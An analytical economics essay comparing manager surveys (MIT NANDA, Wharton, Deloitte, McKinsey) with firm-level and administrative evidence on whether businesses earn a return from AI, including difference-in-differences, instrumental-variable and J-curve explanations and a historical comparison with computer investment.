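A trial or a business case covers one product at a time, so researchers who want to know how many firms profit from AI usually ask managers. The answers vary widely. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Three months later, *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reported that 74 percent of decision-makers at large American firms considered their firm's ROI positive. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some contribution to EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes. In *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, most executives said that a typical AI project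 took two to four years to bring a satisfactory return.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who answered, what they were answering and which firms the researchers counted.

| | Challapally and colleagues | Korst and Puntoni | Deloitte | Tinkoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | People from 52 organisations, interviewed, and 153 senior leaders at four conferences | 801 decision-makers at US firms with at least 1,000 employees | 1,854 senior executives in 14 countries in Europe and the Middle East | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries |
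| Dates | January–June 2025 | June–July 2025 | August–September 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Subject of the main result | Success with task-specific AI tools | ROI of generative AI, judged from conversations at work | Time until a typical AI project brings a return | Any contribution of AI to EBIT |
| Period | Six months after a pilot | To date | Open | Not specified |
| Percentage of what | Organisations, including those that never tried such a tool | All respondents | Executives at firms already using AI daily | Respondents |
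| Who ran or paid for it | Project NANDA at MIT, which develops technology for AI agents | A Wharton research centre and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy | Deloitte, which advises firms on AI | McKinsey, which advises firms on AI |

### What the 5 percent counted

The summary of *The GenAI Divide* gives two versions of its main claim: 95 percent of organisations are getting no return, and only 5 percent of AI pilots are producing millions of dollars in value. Fortune (2025) repeated the first, reporting that 95 percent of organisations saw no effect on profit from their formal AI investments, but the figures behind the claim are narrower in scope.

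| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 5 percent is the share of organisations that succeeded with a task-specific tool, meaning AI built or adapted for a particular job such as reviewing contracts. Another 15 percent ran a pilot without success, and 80 percent never ran one, so a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

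Far more organisations, 40 percent, successfully implemented general chatbots. Challapally and colleagues left chatbots out of the 5 percent because they thought these tools mainly helped individuals and did little for profit. The headline figure therefore excludes the kind of AI most firms were using.

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A firm could qualify without measuring profit, while one with a modest but real return might not. An appendix defines success differently, as getting past the pilot stage with measurable targets, with ROI measured six months after the pilot. Large firms typically took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so many of their projects would have been unfinished at that point.

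The interviewers also asked executives whether they had seen measurable ROI from any use of generative AI. This question is the closest to the headline claim, but *The GenAI Divide* doesn't report the share who said yes.

The 5 percent may also represent only two or three organisations, if it refers to the 52 that were interviewed. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true share between about 2 and 16 percent, and this sample wasn't random. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their figures "directionally accurate". They also had an interest in the result, because they recommend replacing today's tools with AI agents that remember and learn, and name NANDA's own technology as part of the solution.

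### What managers mean by a positive ROI

Korst and Puntoni asked decision-makers what the ROI of their organisation's generative AI had been so far, "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". Respondents didn't have to calculate the ROI or check any accounts. About 35 percent called it significantly positive and 39 percent called it positive to a lesser degree, for a total of 74 percent. 9 percent were neutral, 3 percent reported a negative ROI and 12 percent said it was too early to tell.

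The survey gave "clear financial returns or major operational improvements" as examples of a significantly positive ROI. A manager whose team now finishes its reports a day sooner could reasonably choose that answer, even if the firm's profit had not risen.

According to the same survey, 72 percent of organisations formally measure the ROI of generative AI, but they often measure something other than financial return. Respondents whose organisations did any measuring could pick several methods. The most common, at 47 percent, was employee engagement or productivity, such as clicks and hours of use. Only 46 percent of these respondents, or about 43 percent of the whole sample, said their organisation tracked profits or losses from generative AI. At least 31 percent of all respondents must therefore have reported a positive ROI without saying that their organisation tracked AI's effect on profit.

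Answers also depended on rank, industry and firm size. Among vice-presidents and above, 81 percent reported a positive ROI, compared with 69 percent of managers and directors. The share was 88 percent in technology and telecoms but 54 percent in retail. At firms with annual revenue of $2 billion or more, the share was 57 percent, largely because a quarter of their respondents thought it was too early to say.

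### Two to four years, or 10 months?

Forrester's business case for Copilot had a payback period of 10 months. Only 6 percent of the executives in Deloitte's survey reported a return from a typical AI project within a year, and even for the most successful projects the figure was 13 percent. Deloitte contrasts this with an expected payback of 7 to 12 months for technology investments generally. That benchmark comes from an article by Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells such technology, so it is weak evidence of how long technology investments take to pay back.

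The executives were also describing a satisfactory return, which takes longer to reach than payback. An executive who wanted an ROI of at least 50 percent would say that Forrester's hypothetical firm took about two years to reach it.

Some of the difference is probably because the executives were considering harder projects. They were thinking of all kinds of AI, including systems that require a firm to clean up its data and reorganise its work first, while Copilot is added to software the firm already has. Every organisation in the survey already used AI daily, so the slow returns don't come from firms that had yet to start.

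One energy and industrial executive told Deloitte that some projects had achieved "a 100% ROI", returning two to three euros a year for every euro invested. By the usual formula, those returns give an ROI of 100 to 200 percent in the first year alone and a payback period of four to six months. If executives use the term this loosely in interviews, they probably do so in questionnaires too.

### Personal productivity and company profit

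McKinsey asked respondents about themselves as well as their organisations, and 80 percent of those who used AI in their own work said it had improved their productivity. They chose from a list of possible effects, so someone who saved five minutes a week could tick the same box as someone who saved a day. About 44 percent held top executive posts, so they were not mainly junior staff.

The 37 percent who reported a contribution to EBIT were making a harder judgement, that AI had changed the whole organisation's profit after costs. Many respondents who saw no such change still reported savings or extra revenue in particular departments.

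Only about 6 percent of respondents were what Tinkoff and colleagues call "AI high performers", meaning that they attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. A firm can earn a high return on AI without meeting this standard. Forrester's imaginary firm, for example, has an ROI of 116 percent on Copilot. At the profit margin Forrester used, the firm would earn about $488 million a year. Copilot's net benefit in the third year is $17 million, or 3.5 percent of that profit, which is below the 5 percent threshold even if all the saved time counts as profit.

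Tinkoff and colleagues report that high performers redesign their work around AI far more often than others do. These redesigns may help explain their profits, but there were only 92 high performers, and firms with good results may find it easier to justify a redesign. High performers are also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's effects, so some of them may be no more successful than their rivals, just better at detecting their gains.

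### How 100 firms can give four different answers

A hypothetical group of 100 firms shows how much survey results depend on the question asked. Twelve of the firms don't use AI, the other 88 use it with varying success, and every manager answers honestly.

| Firms | What happened | Success with a task-specific tool? | Noticeable rise in sales per employee? | Any gain in EBIT? | Positive ROI in the manager's opinion? |
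|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A custom tool transformed an important process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Sales staff with chatbots won many more customers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 26 | Chatbots let the firm cancel a small outside contract | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 37 | Staff save time, but sales and costs are unchanged | No | No | No | Yes |
| 14 | The firm uses AI without any benefit so far | No | No | No | No |
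| 12 | The firm doesn't use AI | No | No | No | No |
| 100 | Firms answering yes | 5 | 11 | 37 | 74 |

A journalist could write that AI fails at 95 percent of these firms or that it is profitable at 74 percent of them. The figures also change with the denominator. Excluding the 12 firms that don't use AI, 84 percent of managers report a positive ROI and 42 percent of firms have a gain in EBIT. If only 20 firms had ever tried a task-specific tool, the success rate among them would be 25 percent. If each of those 20 had run five pilots, and the five successful firms had one success each, 5 percent of pilots would have succeeded.

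These percentages are shares of firms, not returns on investment (ROI). They don't reflect how much each firm gained or lost, so a group with a smaller share of profitable firms can have a higher ROI. Suppose each of 100 firms spends $1 million on AI. If five of them get back $30 million each and the other 95 get nothing, the group's ROI is 50 percent. If 74 firms get back $1.1 million each and the other 26 get nothing, the group's ROI is minus 19 percent.

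### The economists' survey

The best sample comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), by economists who worked with central banks. They asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and don't pay them. People sometimes pretend to be executives to earn a fee, and the paper cites research that found as many as 80 percent of respondents in some paid online surveys were impostors. The panels cover firms of many sizes and industries, and ten years of American and British answers on sales and employment closely follow the national statistics.

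The executives reported how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, choosing between no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5 percent, and a rise or fall of more than 5 percent. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee, and over 90 percent reported none on the number of employees. In an earlier version of the paper, the share reporting no effect was over 80 percent.

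Yotzov and colleagues averaged the answers by counting a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over three years. If the whole gain came from firms that used AI, their average gain would be about 0.4 percent.

The same executives expected much more from the next three years. A quarter of them predicted a small rise in productivity, 12 percent predicted a large one and 60 percent predicted no effect. Treating the remaining 3 percent as small falls gives:

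25% × 2.5 + 12% × 7.5 − 3% × 2.5 = 1.45

This is close to the published average of 1.4 percent, which is nearly five times the gain reported for the past three years. The result depends partly on the value assigned to the large rises. Using 10 percent instead of 7.5 would raise the average to about 1.75 percent. American executives were the most optimistic, expecting 2.3 percent, while those in Germany and Australia expected 0.9 percent.

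Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' forecasts of their firms' sales with actual sales a year later and called the forecasts accurate. But in one of the two countries they checked, a firm that had predicted 10 percentage points more growth than another grew on average only about 5 points more. The forecasts were informative but too extreme. Predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder than predicting next year's sales.

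About 3,000 American workers answered similar questions. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9 percent and employment by 0.5 percent over three years, whereas American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2 percent.

A firm can report "no effect" on sales per employee and still earn a good return on its AI spending. Suppose a quarter of its staff each save 19 minutes a day (the British pensions department's estimate) out of seven and a half hours, and half of that time becomes useful work. The firm's productivity rises by about 0.5 percent. That could easily cover the price of the licences, but few executives could distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations in sales. Sales per employee also doesn't capture the savings when a firm uses AI to replace an outside supplier, because costs fall while sales and staff stay the same.

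### Why managers misjudge returns

Managers who chose an AI project, or whose careers depend on it, have a reason to see it as a success. This could explain why senior people were more positive in the survey by Korst and Puntoni. Vice-presidents may also know more about the firm's finances than the managers below them, but those managers are closer to the work and would notice first if a tool saved no time. Even people with nothing to defend can be badly wrong about AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's first experiment were.

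Managers who judge AI's returns from conversations probably also overlook costs. They hear about the report that took an hour instead of a day, but much less about the hours colleagues spent on training and checking. Fear of missing out also pushes firms to adopt AI. One telecoms and technology executive told Deloitte that firms were adopting it "even if they don't know what the output is". Managers who have made such a decision find it awkward to admit that nothing came of it.

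Other errors make returns look too small. Firms often introduce AI while reorganising teams or improving their data, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. An energy and industrial executive told Deloitte that the company could make only a "ballpark estimate" of AI's share of the benefit. Such a firm might credit the whole gain to the reorganisation. Gains scattered across thousands of employees are even harder to find. A procurement executive at a large drug company asked Challapally and colleagues how to justify a tool that made the team faster but didn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs.

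Some gains come from AI the firm doesn't know about. In the same study, people at over 90 percent of companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription. If an employee pays for a chatbot and finishes work early, the firm won't count the time saved in the ROI of its AI projects.

Avoided spending is also easy to miss, because it never appears in the accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said they had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. Such a firm's costs may look the same as last year's, even though they would have risen without the agents.

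These errors affect the surveys differently. Almost two-thirds of respondents in the British panel have been finance directors, who know the accounts but may not notice time savings that don't show up there. Korst and Puntoni questioned managers from departments such as marketing, IT and human resources, who see the time savings but may not know whether the firm earned any more as a result. The 74 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many firms profit, and the 89 percent reporting no effect probably includes many with small gains. McKinsey's 37 percent comes closest to answering the question most readers have, but it still depends on each respondent's guess about what profit would have been without AI.

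### Little sign of a change in 2026

In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, the most recent of the five, the share of respondents reporting a contribution to EBIT and the share of high performers were both about the same as in 2025. But among organisations using AI, the share extending it across the whole enterprise had risen from 38 to 44 percent. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* says that AI is "finally paying off", although it also notes that the 37 percent hadn't changed.

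The percentage of firms reporting a gain could stay flat even as gains grow, because a firm whose gain doubles still counts only once. If many gains had grown large, however, there should have been more high performers. Rising bills may have offset some of the benefit, since one in five respondents said running costs had made their organisation limit its use of AI.

Expectations have risen faster than reported results. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9 percent. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey only 14 percent said that it had, but 39 percent expected a reduction in the year ahead. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, so by early 2029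 they should be able to compare the 1.4 percent productivity gain that executives expected with the gain they report.

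## Do firms that adopt AI pull ahead? Evidence from official records and company accounts

Economists have begun to match official records of pay and hours, and the accounts that firms file, with information on who uses AI. They use these sources because, unlike surveys of managers, they don't depend on what managers notice and remember. The main difficulty is selection, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from other firms in ways that would have made them grow anyway.

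Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, though not always in performance. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found that Danish firms' use of AI was more closely associated with their size, digital infrastructure and staff education than with their performance. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that size and structured management predicted AI use in American factories, but earlier productivity didn't. Even so, a large and well-managed firm may outgrow its rivals for reasons unrelated to AI, and a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would then overstate AI's effect.

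### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good records for studying this question. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to official monthly data on pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers.

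Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But both groups had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. To separate that older advantage from any effect of chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

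Invented figures for monthly pay in kroner show how it works.

| | Before ChatGPT | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 54,500 | 57,225 | +5% |
| Non-users | 50,000 | 52,500 | +5% |
| Users' advantage | 9% | 9% | None |

Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of zero for chatbots' effect on pay, because pay grew by 5 percent in both groups. Comparing only the later figures would suggest that chatbots raise pay by 9 percent. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed advantage, such as talent, that raises users' pay in both periods, but it assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard also subtracted that trend.

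They found average effects on pay and hours close to zero, and their estimates rule out anything larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. It also held where employers combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot. None of the 11 occupations had a significant change in pay, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

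Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed within 2 percent of the trend at other workplaces. Young workers' share of jobs had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points across these occupations. The researchers estimate employers that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline.

Comparing users with non-users would miss any effect that chatbots had on both groups alike, such as holding down pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

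### What users did with the time they saved

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), users estimated that they saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. This is far below the 15 percent gain in the call-centre study. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that experiments have concentrated on occupations where chatbots help most, and that ordinary workplaces give their staff less support. If half the time saved became useful work, a saving of 2.8 percent would lower the three-year ROI in Forrester's model of Copilot from 116 to about 65 percent.

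About 85 percent of users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they used it for extra breaks or leisure. The 85 percent isn't a recapture rate, and neither is the similar figure from the British pensions department.

Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers were active on chatbots, compared with 8 percent where employers had done nothing. Roughly two-fifths of the new tasks involved producing content such as drafts and ideas, about a third involved checking AI's output or complying with rules on its use, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into the workplace.

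AI also created new work for people who had never used a chatbot. Ten percent of such teachers reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to how their students used it. AI can therefore add to a school's workload even if the school hasn't bought any, and a buyer's ROI calculation would not include that work.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch, especially to IT support and office work. Users who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Most of that difference can't safely be called a return on AI. People often change occupation to earn more, and the comparison group includes everyone who didn't change. Moving to occupations that generally pay better accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points. Some people may also have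 started using a chatbot because their new job was unfamiliar, rather than used one to get the job. In any case, too few users switched to raise average earnings.

### Unchanged pay, unknown profit

In their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't measure chatbots' effect on firms' output or profit because their financial data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

A firm's return on AI can vary widely even when employees' pay and hours don't change. Suppose an employee who uses a chatbot costs the firm $80,000 a year and saves 2.8 percent of working time, worth $2,240. The firm gains that amount, less the cost of the tool, if the employee spends the saved time on equally valuable work, but gains nothing if the time goes to correcting the chatbot's drafts and attending meetings about AI policy. The gain could also go to customers through lower prices.

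In the Danish records, employers had not, on average, turned hours saved with AI into a lower wage bill by the end of 2024. This is evidence against the common claim that a business case can count saved hours as wage savings.

### Smaller Danish firms hired less

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, later found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that employment at early adopters fell relative to other firms. They projected each firm's employment from its 2021–2022 trend, then compared how far firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and firms without AI departed from their projections. Employment at adopters fell about 6 percent further below trend than at non-adopters after two years, and about 11 percent further by late 2025.

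The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment fell about 15 percent below trend. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Across all adopters, employment fell 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below in others. Wages didn't respond to adoption.

Several differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Bonin and colleagues followed firms for almost a year longer and looked only at early adopters. They used firms' own reports of adopting any kind of AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard relied on workers' reports that their employer encouraged chatbot use. The projections could also mislead because they rest on two years of recovery from the pandemic. If future adopters grew unusually fast in those years, a return to normal growth would look like a shortfall. Bonin and colleagues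 don't claim that AI caused the fall, since a firm may plan its AI use and hiring together.

Even if AI did cause the lower employment, the return depends on what happened to output. A firm that produces as much as planned with 15 percent fewer people has made a large gain, while one whose sales also fell by 15 percent has only become smaller. Annual accounts are too imprecise to help much. When Bonin and colleagues used them to repeat their employment analysis for the same firms, the margin of error ran from about −8 to +5 percent. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

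### European firms: 4 percent more output per worker

Company accounts are more useful in a larger sample. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) combines a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union with the firms' financial statements. The researchers estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4 percent on average, without reducing employment in the short run.

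Selection is a serious problem in this sample, because 45 percent of large firms used AI but only 24 percent of small ones did. Aldasoro and colleagues addressed it with an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but has no other connection with its productivity. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in investment, innovation, management and financing. They used the share of those American firms that used AI in place of the European firm's own decision.

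In a simplified example, 40 percent of the American counterparts of one group of European firms use AI, against 20 percent for a second group. If European adoption differs by the same 20 points and the first group is 0.8 percent more productive, the estimated effect of AI is:

0.8% ÷ 0.20 = 4%

Unusually good managers who adopt AI early don't raise this estimate, because it doesn't depend on which individual firms in each group chose AI. But the estimate is right only if the 0.8 percent comes entirely from AI. The sectors in which American firms use AI may also have better data, newer software or faster-growing demand on both sides of the Atlantic, and any of these could raise productivity. The researchers also had only about 800 American firms to draw matches from. The survey question covered "big data analytics and AI", so the adopters include firms that used older methods of analysing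 data.

A 4 percent rise in labour productivity can also come from a poor investment. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment, software or other capital, which the firm has to pay for. A common rule of thumb is that 1 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by a third of a percent. By that rule, a 4 percent gain requires 12 percent more capital per worker.

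For a hypothetical firm with $10 million of yearly output and $20 million of capital, this means spending $2.4 million to gain $400,000 a year. If the new capital lasts 10 years, the ROI over its life is 67 percent. If it lasts five years, as software might, the ROI is minus 17 percent. The calculation leaves out the higher wages the study also found at firms that adopted AI, which would reduce the owners' share.

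The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, which gives some reason to doubt that large productivity gains from AI explain why the small Danish firms were hiring less.

### American factories: losses first, growth later

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI initially reduced productivity at US factories. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau on a 2021 survey, which found that about 23 percent of plants used some AI, such as cameras that detect faulty products or software that predicts when a machine will break down. The survey predates ChatGPT, and these systems are harder to install than a chatbot.

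The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and measured its relationship with total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. They used three methods to address selection. Each estimate below is for a rise in the index of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much plants or firms differ.

| Method | How it deals with selection | Difference in productivity |
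|---|---|---|
| Comparison of plants in 2021 | Holds constant size, industry, capital, management, staff education and other software | −1.33% |
| Same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Compares each firm with its own past | About −2% |
| Instrumental variable | Uses whether a plant reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier | About −44% |

The first method shows that a simple comparison can mislead. McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI produced more, but most of that advantage disappeared when they compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also allowed for the plants' capital, plants that used more AI produced less.

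The second method removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms, such as a good location, but not of other changes that happened at the same time as adoption. It also assumes that practically no firm used AI in 2012.

The estimate of 44 percent applies only to plants that adopted AI but wouldn't have if they had lacked the expertise. These were about 3 percent of the sample, and most had less of their information in digital form than the average plant. The estimate is also fragile. Plants that didn't report a lack of expertise used only about 8 percent more AI and were slightly less productive, and the method scales up that small shortfall to match a much larger increase in AI use. It would also magnify any part of the shortfall that had another cause. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign of such a problem, but they don't treat the 44 percent as typical.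 The losses of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the average adopter.

There is direct evidence that disruption contributed to the losses. In the instrumental-variable estimates, adopting AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more industrial robots and employ fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. Many of these older plants gave up established routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, which may explain about half of their loss.

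Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster between 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over those four years, while manufacturing employment overall fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger businesses, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity.

These later gains include only firms that survived. If 100 equal-sized firms adopted AI, 20 closed and the other 80 grew by 5 percent, the survivors would show growth even though the group's total output had fallen by 16 percent. A fair comparison would count closures among firms with and without AI. McElheran and colleagues also don't know the exact year in which each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the losses last or whether the later growth makes up for them.

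### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea of a "productivity J-curve", a fall followed by a larger rise, for technologies with many uses, such as computers and AI. Firms can't get much from such a technology until they have redesigned their work around it. The redesign, the training and the cleaned-up data are assets because they bring benefits for years, but firms usually record the spending as a cost in the year it occurs.

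Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, and 10 of them spend a year redesigning its work for AI. Its measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million. If the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm's actual output is still $10 million, but the statistics omit the redesign. The error reverses later, when the redesign helps raise output. Because nobody recorded it as an asset, the firm's workers and machines then appear more productive than they are.

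ROI behaves similarly. The imaginary project below needs $400,000 for reorganisation at the start and $100,000 a year for licences. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| | Benefits | Licences | Reorganisation | ROI with reorganisation booked at once | ROI with reorganisation spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 | 400 | −80% | −50% |
| Year 2 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200% | 50% |
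| Year 3 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400% | 150% |
| Year 4 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400% | 150% |
| All four years | 1,400 | 400 | 400 | 75% | 75% |

A finance director who adds up the first two years finds costs of $600,000 and benefits of $400,000, an ROI of minus 33 percent. If the director counted only half the cost of the reorganisation, the share the firm has used up by then, the ROI would be zero. An analyst who looks only at the fourth year makes the opposite mistake and reports an ROI of 400 percent, because that year's costs don't include the reorganisation.

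Spreading the cost removes only part of the early loss. The first-year ROI is still minus 50 percent because the benefits take time to build up. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses in American factories came mainly from real disruption rather than unrecorded assets.

### Telling a J-curve from a low return

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas suggests that the economy may be on the falling part of a J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results are consistent with one. Those results would also fit chatbots being worth little to employers, because a good investment and a bad one can look the same in the first year or two. Unless the J-curve explanation includes a date by which gains should arrive, it is compatible with any poor result.

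If the J-curve explains low returns, firms that spent more on redesigning their work should do worse at first and better later than firms that only bought licences. A firm that reorganised nothing has no hidden asset to raise its returns later, so the J-curve probably doesn't explain a low return after two years.

In Denmark, a quarter of the new tasks involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, which could be an investment because much of that work should end. A third involved checking and compliance, which looks more like a running cost that will last as long as people use the tool. If checking still takes as much time per task after several years, the early losses weren't all investment.

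Productivity must also rise well above where it would have been without AI. Suppose AI lowers a firm's output by 2 percent for three years, then raises it to 1 percent above what it would have been without AI. Without discounting, the firm needs six years of gains to make up for the losses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it needs more than 11. Few finance directors would approve such a project, even though its results would follow a J-curve.

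The gains may not last that long, because AI changes quickly. A firm that redesigned its work around the chatbots of 2024 may have to redesign it again for AI agents before the first reorganisation has paid for itself.

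## Who keeps the gains: computers in large firms, and chatbots today

A firm that reorganises successfully around AI may still earn no more than before, because competition can force it to pass the gain on to its customers. Economists faced this problem in the early 1990s, when studies disagreed about whether companies' heavy spending on computers had been worthwhile. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity, business profitability, and consumer surplus*, argued that researchers were mixing up three questions: whether computers raise output, whether they raise profit, and whether they benefit customers. Their study of large American firms found gains in output and consumer surplus but no unusually high profits.

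### Computers in large firms

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) reported an earlier version of the results in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, covering 367 firms between 1988 and 1992. They took computer spending from a yearly survey of companies in the top half of the Fortune 500 lists and matched it with the companies' accounts. The average firm had sales of $8.4 billion a year and owned computers worth $110 million.

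To measure productivity, they estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses:

V = A × Cᵃ × Kᵇ × Lᶜ

V is value added, roughly what a firm's own staff and equipment contribute to its sales. C is computers, K is other capital, L is labour, and A allows for the year and the industry. The exponent a is the percentage by which value added rises when a firm has 1 percent more computer capital, and the estimate was 0.0307. Since computers were worth about 3.55 percent of a year's value added, the yearly return on an extra dollar of computers was:

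0.0307 ÷ 0.0355 = 86.5 percent

Other capital returned about 9 percent. Computers go out of date much faster than buildings, but their return would have exceeded the cost of owning them even if that cost were 34 percent of their value each year.

The 86.5 percent figure probably overstates the return on computers. Firms that expected to grow may have bought more of them, and many firms also retrained staff and changed procedures. In *Beyond computation*, a later paper, Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that the capital associated with computers, including intangible assets such as training and new procedures, may be at least five times the recorded amount. If so, the 86.5 cents was a return on at least $5 rather than $1, or at most about 17 percent.

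Hitt and Brynjolfsson tested whether firms with more computers were more profitable than other firms of similar size in the same sector. They found no link between computers and return on assets or return on equity. Shareholder returns were slightly lower at firms with more computers, but only in one of the five years.

They acknowledged that this was a weak test. If their productivity estimate was right, computers should have raised the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points, but the test's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, was 0.95 points. The firms could therefore have earned that extra profit without the test detecting it.

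The third method used the rapid fall in the price of computing power. A firm that would have bought a computer at last year's price gains the whole price cut, and a firm that buys only because of the cut gains part of it. Adding up these gains gives the extra area under the demand curve:

Gain in surplus = average share of computers in value added × fall in the logarithm of their price × value added

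For 1990, this gives 2.69 percent × 0.18 × $848.5 billion, or about $4.1 billion. By 1992 the yearly gain had reached $7.5 billion.

Strictly, these are gains to the firms that bought computers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson called them consumer surplus because, in theory, competitive firms pass the benefit of a cheaper input on to their customers, but they didn't observe customers paying less. The method also assumes that the last dollar spent on computers just paid for itself, which conflicts with the high return they found with the production function. The study is good evidence that a productive tool needn't produce visible profits, but weaker evidence of how much customers gained.

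### When every firm has the same tool

If a firm cuts its costs with a tool that rivals can also buy, they can match it, and new firms can enter the market. A firm can keep earning unusually high profits only if something holds competitors back, such as a patent, the advantages of large size or access to something scarce. Hitt and Brynjolfsson gave the examples of cash machines and computerised share trading, which benefited customers greatly. Every competitor could eventually get the technology, so the firms that invested in it couldn't keep the full value.

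Ten imaginary firms each sell 100,000 units of the same product a year at $10 each. A unit also costs $10 to make, including the normal return that investors require, so the firms earn no extra profit. An AI tool then saves $1.25 per unit and costs 25 cents per unit, which cuts the unit cost by 10 percent, to $9.

| | No firm has the tool | One firm has it | All ten have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $10 | $9 |
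| First adopter's unit cost | $10 | $9 | $9 |
| First adopter's extra profit | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Units sold by all ten firms | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Gain in consumer surplus | $0 | $0 | $1,050,000 |

While only one firm has the tool, it keeps charging $10, so customers gain nothing and the firm earns an extra $1 on each unit. It spends $25,000 on the tool and saves $125,000, an ROI of 400 percent.

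Once all ten firms have the tool, any firm that charges more than $9 loses its customers to a cheaper rival. The price falls to $9, and in this example sales rise by 10 percent. Customers save $1 on each of the million units they were already buying. Buyers of the additional 100,000 units gain an average of 50 cents per unit, because some would have paid almost $10 and others only $9. Customers gain a total of $1.05 million a year, more than ten times what the first adopter ever earned from the tool.

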